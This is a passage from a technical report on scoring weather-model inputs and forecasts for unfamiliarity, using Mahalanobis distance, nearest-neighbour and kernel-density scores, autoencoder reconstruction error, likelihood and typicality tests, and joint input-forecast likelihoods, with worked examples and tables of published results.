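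The two days score differently because the data vary more in one direction than in the other. Wind and slope usually rise and fall together, so the variance in that direction is 1.9, while the variance in the direction where one rises as the other falls is only 0.1. Both days have an ordinary squared distance of 8 from the average, and dividing by the variance in each day's direction gives scores of 4.2 and 80. The score therefore depends heavily on the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate.

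The formula also assumes that the training data form a single cloud around their average. If a region has a wet regime and a dry regime with little in between, the average state lies between them and gets a distance of zero, even though it rarely occurs.

### Too many values and too few states

On a 30 km grid, a map has about half a million points. A state made up of around a hundred maps has some 50 million values, so the covariance matrix would have 2.5 million billion entries. The training period of AIFS Single, 1979 to 2022, contains only about 64,000 six-hourly states, so they can vary in at most about 64,000 directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

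Because weather persists from day to day, the number of independent states is much smaller than the total. If states five days apart count as independent, 44 years contain about 3,200 of them, and about 800 of those fall in a given 90-day season.

Having more states than variables isn't enough either. With 1,000 normally distributed variables and 1,500 independent states, the training states have an average squared distance of about 1,000, but new states from the same distribution average about 3,000. A threshold based on the training states would flag every new analysis. A centre should instead set the threshold using years it left out of the covariance estimate.

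One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations. This raises the smallest variances, which makes the score more stable but less sensitive. If shrinkage cuts the correlation in the example from 0.9 to 0.81, the contradictory day's squared distance falls from 80 to 42, while the other day's stays close to 4.

The other remedy is to describe each state with fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping only the few directions in which the training data vary most. In the two-variable example, if PCA keeps one direction, the day at (2, 2) still scores 4.2, but the day at (2, −2) now scores zero because it was unusual only in the direction that PCA discarded.

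A second term can recover the lost information. It is the squared difference between the original state and the version rebuilt from the retained components, which is 0 for the first day and 8 for the second. *MouldIt* (2026), a study of faults in injection moulding, combines the distance in the reduced space with the reconstruction error in one score, and compares each term with its 95th percentile from normal production cycles. It also applies shrinkage.

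Neural networks can also compress a state, but the compressed state may still be large. The network in *A unified neural background-error covariance model* (2025) represents an ERA5 state with 12,100 numbers, nearly four times the roughly 3,200 independent states in the record.

The score can also use the forecast model's features, which are the values its internal layers compute. For example, Aurora's encoder turns 13 pressure levels into three internal levels and keeps a separate description of the surface, according to *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (2025). The model computes these features anyway, but someone has to choose which layer to use.

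The choice of layer can decide whether the score works. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays of patients without pacemakers or other devices, then tested whether the distance could pick out X-rays with pacemakers. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. One network's AUROC was 57% at the last hidden layer, the usual choice, and 75% at the best layer, though finding the best layer required knowing which X-rays showed pacemakers. When they trained on men's X-rays and tested on women's, a different layer worked best. Likewise, the layer of a weather model that best reveals a wrong sea-ice field may be a poor choice for revealing an unusual storm.

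### Season, region and scale

As in the drift tests, subtracting the normal value for the date removes the seasonal change in the average, but the variances and correlations also change with the season. A centre could estimate the covariance from the same 90 days of every year, but that leaves only about 800 independent states. A wider window gives a steadier estimate but mixes weather from different seasons.

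A single score for the whole globe can also hide a local anomaly. Suppose a centre divides the world into 100 regions with ten independent, normally distributed features each. The global squared distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If one feature in one region is five standard deviations from normal, it adds about 25 to the total, which is less than the standard deviation. The squared distance for that region alone averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same anomaly stands out.

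Regional scores produce more false alarms, as do separate control charts for each region. Setting the threshold from the highest regional score of each past day avoids this, but then only larger anomalies trigger an alarm.

The comparison area also matters. The Dubai storm was unprecedented locally, but not when compared with similar storms across the hemisphere.

### Comparing with individual past states

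A nearest-neighbour score is the distance, in feature space, from a new analysis to its *k*-th closest training state. The centre stores the features of every training state but needs no average or covariance matrix. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses the 50th neighbour to look for unusual road scenes. It averages each image's features first, so, like a global weather score, it has difficulty detecting small local anomalies.

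*ReMaD* (2026) points out that searching the stored samples becomes computationally demanding for large datasets. Compressing the weather states makes this manageable. With 1,000 features each, 64,000 states take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, compared with some 13 terabytes for the uncompressed fields.

The persistence of weather is a bigger problem than the computation required. The closest match to a training state is usually the same weather six hours earlier, so training states have very close neighbours and any new analysis looks remote by comparison. To set a fair threshold, the centre must exclude the days around each training state when it searches for that state's neighbours.

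Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. If states have two independent standard normal features, the squared distance between two random states averages 4, with a standard deviation of 4. With 1,000 such features, it averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of only 89, so nearly all past states are about equally far away.

Meteorologists use this idea when they forecast from analogues, which are past days with weather patterns like the present one. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a Hong Kong system for daily rainfall that uses ten variables at six levels from ERA5 for 1979 to 2020. The system searches for similar days using features that a neural network extracts from these maps. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance between the present pattern and its best analogue,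 and a large distance means the pattern has no close precedent.

The Hong Kong system covers only East Asia, and close matches are much easier to find for one region than for the whole globe. If one past state in 20 is a fair match for today's weather in any one region, matching ten independent regions at once would take about 10 trillion past states. A search of 64,000 states would typically match only three or four regions at once. Every global analysis is therefore unprecedented, so a useful score has to compare regions or strongly compressed states.

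Kernel density estimation replaces the single neighbour with a sum over all of them. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, define the density of a new case as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa\big(g(x),\,g(x_i)\big),$$

where $g$ gives the network's features, the $x_i$ are the $N$ training cases, and the kernel $\kappa$ is large for similar features and small for different ones. The OOD score is $1/p(x)$. A case counts as unfamiliar if its density is lower than that of every training case.

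The kernel width is hard to choose. If it is too narrow, only near-copies of training states look familiar, and if it is too wide, everything does. The threshold rule also inflates the density of each training case by counting the case as its own neighbour. For weather, the rule would again have to leave out the surrounding days.

The same paper computes a second density from validation cases that the model got wrong. A forecast centre could do the same with the starting states of past busts (very poor forecasts). Such a score could flag a kind of storm that is common in the training data but that the model tends to underpredict, which distance from the training data cannot do. However, it needs a good number of past busts, which are rare by definition.

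On images, kernel density can do much worse than nearest-neighbour distance. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) compared several scores on the features of a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For unfamiliar images of a similar kind, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 91% and kernel density had 60%. Both scores used the same features, so the features contained useful information that the kernel estimate missed.

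### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary states, it should reconstruct similar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an OOD score. The centre runs each new analysis through the stored network and measures the difference between the analysis and its reconstruction.

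*Neural Compression of Atmospheric States* (2024) shows on ERA5 that an autoencoder's reconstruction error can reveal suspect data but can also miss it. The study developed autoencoders to save storage space. When the researchers sorted the reconstruction errors, one of the worst cases was midnight UTC on 31 December 2020, when humidity at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, had patches of suspiciously low values over the southern hemisphere. One autoencoder failed to reproduce the patches, so its error exposed them. A second autoencoder reproduced them, so a monitor based on it would have missed the fault.

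A more powerful autoencoder is therefore not necessarily a better detector. It may reconstruct faults as accurately as real weather, while a weaker one has large errors on real storms. Smooth fields are also easy to compress, so an analysis that has lost detail could have a lower reconstruction error than a normal one.

A large error doesn't reveal its cause. *TRACE* (2026), which applies the method to scientific simulations, notes that an anomaly there may be a rare but real phenomenon rather than a fault. The difference matters to a forecast centre, which should correct the input if the cause is a processing error but treat the forecast with caution if it is a real storm without precedent.

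A monitor can use both reconstruction error and distance. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) test both in a simulated particle accelerator. Their network compresses 16,000 measurements of the beam to three numbers. When they gradually moved a magnet by up to a metre, both the Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers and the reconstruction error rose. Their design switches from a machine-learned controller to a slower, more robust one when the distance is large. They had 680,000 training examples from a simulator that could make more, whereas forecasters have only a few decades of good records of one atmosphere.

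### When unfamiliar data look more likely

A generative model learns to produce new examples like its training data, and some kinds can also give the probability density of any example, called its likelihood. A low likelihood seems the natural sign of unfamiliar input. In a flow model, the network $f$ turns an example $x$ into random noise $z$ by reversible steps, and the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

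The first term is the density of the resulting noise. The second accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Diffusion models such as GenCast's work on a related principle, and a similar calculation gives a likelihood by adding up the stretching along the path from data to noise. Both methods require storing only the trained network.

In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the idea can fail badly. They trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the animals and vehicles it was trained on. The score was 2.39 bits per pixel value for house numbers and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 values, so the total gap is about 3,300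 bits, which makes the typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as the typical new CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per pixel value.

Two other types of generative model had the same fault. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

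Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. The two sets of images have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average, so they sit inside the range of the CIFAR-10 data. A normal distribution shows why this helps them. If a model has learned a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the new data have the same mean but a variance of $s^2$, their average log-likelihood is

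$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which rises as $s^2$ falls. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed the prediction by fading images towards grey, which raised their likelihood.

The same could happen to a weather analysis. Suppose a satellite fails and all anomalies in an analysis shrink by 20%. With 1,000 independent features, the average log-likelihood rises by 180, so the damaged analysis looks far more normal than a good one.

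The Mahalanobis distance $d$ has the same weakness, because the log-likelihood of a normal distribution is a constant minus half of $d^2$. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), the distance was better than comparable scores at detecting some changes to recordings of brain activity, such as shuffled channels. But it did worse than random guessing when a filter had removed the slow fluctuations, and this weakness may be part of the reason.

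### Typical states and the density of states

The state with the highest probability density can be very different from a typical state. With 100 independent standard normal features, the density is highest where every feature is zero, its average. But the squared distance of real cases from that point averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so practically no case comes near it. In weather terms, the highest-density state is a map with exactly normal values everywhere for the date, which never occurs.

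A typicality test therefore raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusual in either direction. Its score is

$$T(x) = \big|-\log q(x) - H\big|,$$

where $q$ is the model's density and $H$ is the average of $-\log q$ over the training data. For the smoothed analysis with 1,000 features, the log-likelihood normally varies with a standard deviation of about 22, so a rise of 180 would stand out at once.

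The original typicality test compared a batch's average likelihood with the training average, and it worked less well on single cases. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that opposite errors can cancel in a single total. If anomalies are 20% too small in half the features and 17% too large in the other half, their sum of squares hardly changes, and the typicality score stays normal.

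Density of states estimation (DoSE) computes several statistics for each case. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and the two terms that make it up. DoSE records how often each value occurs among the training cases, then scores a new case by how rare its values are. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is a count of the states with a given value. A weather version might use the energy at each spatial scale, which would reveal a field that is too smooth at one scale and too noisy at another.

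Morningstar and colleagues compared DoSE with earlier remedies based on other explanations of the failure. One of these blames errors in the model's likelihood and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among five models. Another blames the background of the images and divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained to capture the background alone. These are the AUROC values for Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

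| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | CIFAR-10 upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6% | 52% | 51% |
| Penalty for disagreement | 14% | 53% | 51% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6% | 52% | 51% |
| Typicality, single images | 87% | 55% | 50% |
| DoSE with kernel density | 97% | 57% | 53% |

Reversing the plain likelihood would catch the house numbers but miss random noise, which the unreversed score detected perfectly. DoSE does well on the classic failure but only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-100. Morningstar and colleagues suspect the likelihood ratio would do better with another type of model.

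The last column shows that none of the scores could reliably tell an upside-down photograph from a normal one. They may therefore also miss similar processing errors in weather data, such as a map with north and south exchanged.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can assign extremely high density to a region around simple images that is so thin it holds almost no probability. Its method accepts a case as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the data around it can vary in many independent directions. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) instead measures how strongly a new case would change each layer of a partly trained Glow model, and reports a nearly perfect AUROC on almost all the image pairs it tested.

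### Density depends on the coordinates

A probability density depends on the scale used to express a quantity. Suppose humidity $q$, in suitable units, has the density $e^{-q}$. Then 0.1 has a density of 0.90 and 1 has a density of 0.37, so the drier value ranks as more likely. On a logarithmic scale, the density becomes $q\,e^{-q}$, which reverses the ranking of the same two humidity values, giving 0.09 for the drier one and 0.37 for the other.

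Järve and colleagues therefore asked whether likelihood works better on a network's features than on pixels. They also proved that low density is the best possible score if unfamiliar cases are spread evenly through the space. This condition is hard to meet for weather because nobody knows in which coordinates faulty or unprecedented states would be spread evenly.

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier and computed likelihoods from it. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 87% for similar images and 92% for very different ones, close to the best existing methods. With the more varied ImageNet-200, the AUROC fell to 52% and 64%. The density of the final noise alone did somewhat better, at 59% and 71%, but a simple normal distribution fitted to the same features reached 71% and 77%. They suggest that their diffusion model was too small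 or poorly tuned for 200 classes of image. The simple fit took less than a minute on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a graphics processor.

Computing the likelihood score from features instead of pixels can fix it, but does not do so reliably. The atmosphere is probably closer to the harder case, because it has many kinds of weather and few independent examples of each.

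### Tests on atmospheric data

No published study appears to have computed any of these scores for the starting states of a global machine-learned forecast model and compared the scores with the forecast errors. The closest tests come from climate modelling.

In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to correct a coarse physics-based climate model, one vertical column of air at a time. When the network corrected winds as well as temperature and humidity, the model crashed after 38 days. The researchers then added a detector that switches off the correction wherever a column looks unlike the training data.

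They tried two detectors. One checks whether each value lies within its range in the training data. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data using a weighted sum of kernels centred on a few stored examples. These are the errors in the average temperature and rainfall of year-long runs:

| Model | Columns flagged | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
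|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | – | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction without winds | – | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction without winds, one-class detector on temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Correction with winds, range check on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| Correction with winds, one-class detector on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Correction with winds, one-class detector on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

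The range check flagged nearly as many columns as the one-class detector on temperature, but the temperature error with the range check was more than three times as large. A column can be unusual even if every value in it is within range, as on the windy day with the weak pressure slope. However, when the correction left out winds and was already stable, using the detector to switch it off in 2.5% of columns made the results slightly worse.

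Scoring single columns also avoids two of the problems with scoring global weather maps, because a column has only 79 temperatures, or 158 temperature and humidity values, and every training state supplies thousands of columns. A forecast centre could score columns of its analysis in the same way, although this would miss faults in the horizontal pattern.

This success doesn't carry over directly to forecast alarms. The best detector flagged half of all columns, which was acceptable because the model could fall back on its physics in those columns. A forecaster would ignore an alarm that sounded half the time. The states the detector flagged also came from the model's own run, not from fresh analyses.

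The other test is less encouraging. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) used a small diffusion model, trained on the output of NVIDIA's climate emulator cBottle, to compute the likelihood of real ERA5 temperatures over Antarctica. They tested it on the heatwave of March 2022, when temperatures peaked at −10.1 °C, 39 °C above normal.

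The model gave the heatwave an ordinary likelihood for the time of year. Across the whole dataset, more extreme temperature anomalies did not have lower likelihoods on average. The likelihood mainly followed the seasons, and was highest in summer and lowest in winter. Manshausen and colleagues expect higher likelihoods when natural variability is small, which fits the variance effect in the image experiments. They call this part exploratory and its result largely negative. It covers one variable in one region, and they did not test typicality or DoSE.

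They had more success with ratios of likelihoods. They steered cBottle towards producing tropical cyclones near Miami, then compared each state's likelihood with and without the steering. Averaged over thousands of states, the ratios gave a cyclone frequency that agreed with a direct count. For single states, the ratios varied widely, and computing one took 33 times as long as producing an ordinary sample. A forecast alarm has to score single states, so it could not rely on this averaging.

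The Antarctic heatwave was also well forecast, so a better OOD score would have raised a false alarm. A score based on the input alone can't avoid this, so *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) estimates the joint likelihood of the input and the model's prediction.

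## Scoring the input and the forecast together

An input-only score is the same for every forecast made from one analysis. Suppose one model moves an Atlantic low steadily towards Ireland, while another, starting from the same analysis, keeps it stationary for two days. Both forecasts get the same input-only score, but the second is suspect because such lows rarely stand still. A joint score can reflect this because it compares the input and forecast, as a pair, with the training pairs of starting state and later weather.

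Raonić and colleagues use a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and its forecast, and treat a low value as a warning. They tested the score on simulated waves and fluid flows, humidity forecasts and brain scans.

### From likelihood to error

Their argument starts with a model whose average error over the training distribution is a small number $\varepsilon$. Few cases can then have errors far above $\varepsilon$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$ of cases have an error above $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, at most 10% of cases have an error above 0.1.

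Raonić and colleagues then assume that the joint density $p(x,y)$ of input and true outcome never exceeds 1. Dividing by such a number can only loosen the limit, so the other 90% of cases satisfy

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\varepsilon^{\alpha}}{p(x,y)}.$$

The true outcome $y$ is unknown when the forecast goes out, so they replace it with the prediction $\hat y$. This changes little if the error is small and the density varies smoothly. Taking logarithms gives

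$$\log(\text{error}) \le \alpha\log\varepsilon - \log p(x,\hat y) + \text{a small remainder}.$$

The derivation gives only an upper limit on the error, so an unlikely forecast can still be accurate. It doesn't show that the two sides are roughly equal, in which case the error would double whenever the likelihood halved. The density also plays no essential part in the derivation, because the first inequality would hold with any other number between 0 and 1 in its place. Real densities can exceed 1, and the two log-likelihoods quoted as examples from the wave test are 16 and 20. The 90% refers to cases like the training data, but an alarm matters most for cases unlike it. Raonić and colleagues call the relation between likelihood and error a heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

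In one simple case, the expected error is exactly inversely proportional to the likelihood. Suppose that, given the starting state, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the forecast is its mean. The expected absolute error is $0.80\,\sigma$ and the density at the forecast value is $0.40/\sigma$, so their product is always 0.32. If $\sigma$ rises from 2 K to 4 K, the expected error doubles from 1.6 K to 3.2 K and the density halves from 0.20 to 0.10. If $\sigma$ doubles for each of ten independent temperatures, however, their joint density falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the average error still only doubles. The likelihood would rank these days correctly by expected error, but only past forecasts can show how much error a given likelihood implies.

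### What the forecast adds

The joint log-likelihood splits into two parts,

$$\log p(x,\hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y \mid x).$$

The first is the input-only likelihood. The second measures how plausible the forecast is as a continuation of that input.

Raonić and colleagues illustrate each part with a small network that learns a curve from examples. In one experiment, the training data had ten times as many positive inputs as negative ones, and the network's errors were 3 to 10 times smaller on the positive ones. The input likelihood $p(x)$ reflects this difference.

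In another experiment, positive and negative inputs were equally common, so $p(x)$ did not distinguish them. The curve was a slow wave for negative inputs and a very fast one for positive inputs. The network learned the slow wave but predicted roughly the average for the fast one. A diffusion model trained on the same points concentrated its probability along the slow wave and spread it thinly over the area of the fast one. The joint likelihood was therefore low where the network failed.

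The second part of the score can also detect an averaged forecast. In the earlier example of a storm that will hit either town A or town B, a wind of 20 m/s in both towns never follows such a starting state, so its conditional density is close to zero. But if the possible outcomes are normally distributed, their average is the most likely value. With 1,000 independent features, this average has a log-likelihood about 500 higher than that of a typical outcome. A high score is then a good sign for users who want a low RMSE, but not for those who need to know the peak wind.

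Neither part of the score uses the outcome. If a forecast predicts that a storm will hit town A, its score is the same whether the storm then hits A or B. The score can be low on days when many outcomes are possible, but it can't show which plausible forecast is wrong.

### Computing the likelihood and setting the alarm

The method uses a separate diffusion model, trained on the same pairs as the forecast model, with each input and outcome stacked into one set of maps, $z = (x, y)$. This training doesn't involve the forecast model, so a centre could add the diffusion model without retraining anything already in use.

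For a new case, the forecast model first makes its prediction. A numerical solver then carries the pair $(x, \hat y)$ from data to random noise along the probability-flow equation,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, s(z,t),$$

where $t$ measures the progress towards noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the noise level. The function $s$ is the gradient of the log density at that noise level, which the diffusion model has learned. The noise at the end has a simple known density, and the log-likelihood of the original pair is

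$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) - \int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,(\nabla\cdot s)(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

The integral corrects for how much the flow has squeezed neighbouring pairs together or spread them apart. Computing the divergence $\nabla\cdot s$ exactly would take too long, so the method estimates it from random vectors. In the wave test, using two vectors instead of 32 cut the time per case from 0.21 to 0.02 seconds on one graphics processor and left the AUROC unchanged at about 0.94.

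To set the alarm threshold, Raonić and colleagues compute the score for 32 cases from the training distribution. They raise an alarm when a new score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of those scores. With only four cases, the threshold flagged too many predictions, and it became more stable as they added cases. If the scores are normally distributed, about 7% of ordinary cases fall below the threshold, so a centre with four runs a day would have about two false alarms a week.

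An error counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors in the same training cases. The main text of the paper uses "false positive" both for an alarm on an accurate prediction and for a large error without an alarm. The supplement defines it as a large error without an alarm, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. The clearer terms are missed failure and false alarm. In the wave test, moving the threshold trades one for the other:

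| Standard deviations below the median | Accuracy | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 82.7% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| 1.5 | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| 2.0 | 86.5% | 6.9% | 6.6% |

Accuracy is the share of cases where a large error raised an alarm or a small error didn't. All three columns are shares of all cases, so a missed-failure figure of 4% doesn't mean the score caught 96% of failures. The published rates imply that about 30% of the wave cases had large errors. At the standard threshold, the score therefore missed about one failure in eight, and more than a quarter of its alarms were false.

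### Results on five datasets

The same diffusion model can supply other scores. One measures the curvature of the path from data to noise, and another adds up the size of the gradient $s$ along that path. Other researchers had already used such scores on inputs alone, and Raonić and colleagues adapted them to pairs of input and prediction.

| Dataset | Joint likelihood: accuracy | Path curvature: accuracy | Summed gradient size: accuracy | Joint likelihood: missed failures |
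|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.892 | 4.0% |
| Fluid flow, one training type | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.1% |
| Fluid flow, mixed training types | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.9% |
| Humidity | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 3.4% |
| Brain scans | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.772 | 7.7% |
| Average | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.886 | 3.3% |

The joint likelihood has the best average accuracy, but only because of its result on the mixed flows. On the other four datasets it averages 0.887, against 0.908 for path curvature and 0.910 for summed gradient size. These results support scoring the input and prediction together more strongly than they support using the likelihood to do so.

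On the waves, the joint likelihood also did better than two methods that repeat a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the results differ. Its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.642 and 0.816 for those methods at their best settings.

### Familiar flows that the model could not predict

The mixed-flow test comes closest to a silent failure. The researchers trained the forecast network on three types of two-dimensional flow: random sums of sine waves, collections of vortices, and layers sliding past each other. They then tested it on these and three other types.

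The network did badly on the sine-wave flows even though it had trained on them. Raonić and colleagues say accurate predictions would have required many more examples than the 18,000 simulations in the whole training set. The failed predictions looked reasonable, and only a comparison with the true flow revealed their large errors.

The input-only likelihood was highest for these sine-wave flows and showed no relation to the error across the test. As an alarm, it had an accuracy of 0.404, and four other input-only scores had accuracies of 0.48 to 0.49. The joint likelihood had an accuracy of 0.947 because it was low for the sine-wave predictions. The input-only likelihood was correctly high for the sine-wave inputs, since the training data contained many like them. As with Storm Ciarán, the inputs were familiar but hard to predict from.

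The alarm threshold did depend on knowing which flows were hard. The researchers set both the threshold and the limit for a large error from the vortex and sliding-layer flows alone. Including the sine-wave flows would have changed both. A forecast centre could similarly set its threshold from past forecasts with acceptable errors, but it would first have to verify them.

The network could reach the final time in one jump or through a roll-out of seven steps, and the score averaged the likelihoods of the two results. In a test with another training set, scoring the roll-out alone failed to flag some predictions with relative errors above 20%. The average was stricter because it also reflected failures of the direct jump. AIFS makes only six-hour steps, so it has no direct ten-day forecast to include in the average.

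### Humidity on other continents

The only weather test uses NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis. The forecast network learned to predict surface humidity over part of South America from 2016–2021 data. Raonić and colleagues then tested its 12-hour forecasts for 2023 in the same region and in Africa, Asia, and Australia and Oceania.

Errors were smallest in South America, moderate in Australia and Oceania, and large in Africa and Asia. The joint likelihood flagged most of the Australian cases and all the African and Asian ones. But the published rates imply that about three quarters of all test cases had large errors, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of around 0.75. The joint likelihood's accuracy of 0.956 is less impressive against that baseline, though still much better.

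The test also shifts the region from South America to Africa, which does not happen in global forecasting because a global model is trained on every continent. Coastlines and mountains may be enough to make the two regions easy to tell apart. The paper compares input-only with joint scores on the mixed flows, not on humidity. A more relevant test would keep the region fixed and check whether the score drops before unusually bad forecasts, such as those of a record flood.

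The forecasts were also too smooth, as the researchers expected, because they were made from one variable, with no information about wind or about air entering the region. They still did better than assuming that humidity stays the same.

Finding the worst predictions among familiar cases is harder and more useful. Raonić and colleagues tried this for the waves and for the flow model with one training type. They fitted an exponential curve of error against likelihood to 64 training cases, with a band wide enough to hold 75% of them. Most further cases fell inside the band, but a band wide enough to hold nearly all of them gave a much less precise estimate of the error. They did not report alarm accuracy for this task.

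The same kind of curve can turn the score into an error estimate if some verified test cases are available. For two wave examples, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.21, close to the true errors of 0.097 and 0.227. For a failed sine-wave flow, the estimate of 0.578 ± 0.022 was a clear warning, but it was well above the true error of 0.451. Forecast centres have far more than 64 verified forecasts, so they could fit a separate curve for each season and lead time.

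### When a bad forecast looks likely

A joint score can be high for a wrong prediction, as happened with the brain scans. The network had to mark the pixels that belong to a tumour. When the diffusion model was trained on unaltered scans, it often gave the highest likelihoods to predictions that marked no tumour in a scan that contained one. Most pixels in any scan are healthy, so an empty map closely resembles a typical one. Adding noise to the healthy pixels during training largely fixed this, but the score still missed about a quarter of the worst predictions.

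Rainfall maps have the same structure, because most places are dry most of the time. A forecast of no rain on the day of a flash flood could therefore have a high likelihood. Adding noise to dry areas might help, though nobody appears to have tested it.

A joint score also misses errors that come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones, so a diffusion model trained on it learns that weak winds normally follow a deep low. It would give a high likelihood to a forecast that repeats the mistake. If the training data contain no strong hurricanes, it would also give a high likelihood to a moderate storm paired with a forecast that it stays moderate, even when the real storm is about to intensify. A category 5 storm in the input might set off an alarm because its likelihood is low, but only for forecasts that start after the storm has become that strong.

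The opposite error, a false alarm, can occur when the input is rare but easy to forecast. The French heat of April 2025 and the Antarctic heatwave of 2022 were both well forecast. A low $p(x)$ would lower the joint score of such forecasts even if $p(\hat y \mid x)$ were normal. A centre could avoid this by using only $p(\hat y \mid x)$, but would then lose the warning that few training cases resemble the input.

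As with input-only scores, the choice of variables can reverse which of two cases has the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this problem remains even with a perfect density model. They construct variables that contain the same information as the originals but give every case a density of exactly 1, so neither low density nor a typicality test can identify any case as unusual.

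Changing the variable from rainfall in millimetres to its logarithm multiplies the probability density of a 50 mm forecast by 50 and leaves that of a 1 mm forecast unchanged. This raises the 50 mm forecast's log-likelihood by 3.9 relative to the other, and such differences add up over a map. The forecast error in millimetres stays the same, so no fixed relation between density and error can hold for both variables.

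A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of variables multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) works through a one-dimensional example in which everything is known, and the optimal score for OOD detection there is a likelihood ratio comparing the training density with the density of the unfamiliar cases. For weather, the hard part is specifying what the unfamiliar cases look like. In the same example, the optimal score is different for other tasks, such as choosing which new data to collect.

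### What a global version would need

In the humidity test, each pair of maps had about 33,000 values, and the forecast network was trained on about 63,000 pairs. AIFS takes two global states as input and produces a third, which together have about 150 million values, more than 4,000 times as many as a pair of humidity maps. But the ERA5 data that AIFS Single learned from, for 1979 to 2022, contain only about 64,000 six-hourly states, and many of those show nearly the same weather. A global diffusion model that scores the input and forecast together would probably have to work on compressed states or on one region at a time.

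GenCast has already learned the distribution of the next weather state given the two before it, so in principle it could supply the conditional likelihood of another model's forecast. But GenCast's own small-scale noise might distort this likelihood, for example by making a realistic wind field look too smooth.

Scoring may also take more computation than the wave test suggests, since each likelihood requires several passes through a much larger network. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2026) describes a faster score based on the gradient and curvature of a diffusion model's density. This score also detected changes in robot control tasks, where the data combine the robot's state and its action.

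A centre would then have to decide which pairs to score. Scoring every six-hour step of a roll-out would reveal a step unlike any real change in the weather. But with 40 steps and a false-alarm rate of 7% per step, an ordinary ten-day forecast would set off almost three alarms on average, so the threshold would have to be much stricter. A low that drifts slightly off course at each step might never set off an alarm, because each step is plausible.

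Scoring the starting state together with the day-ten forecast would cover the accumulated drift, but the score would mostly measure how normal the final map looks. After ten days, so many outcomes are possible that the starting state barely constrains the details, so the conditional density approaches the density of ordinary weather for the season.

Each forecast model would also need its own thresholds. When Raonić and colleagues tried three other wave models with the same diffusion model, one had both higher likelihoods and larger errors than the other two. A higher score for AIFS than for GraphCast would therefore not show that the AIFS forecast is better. After an upgrade such as the one from AIFS v1.1 to v2, the centre would have to recalculate the thresholds.

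### PAGER and other scores for numerical predictions

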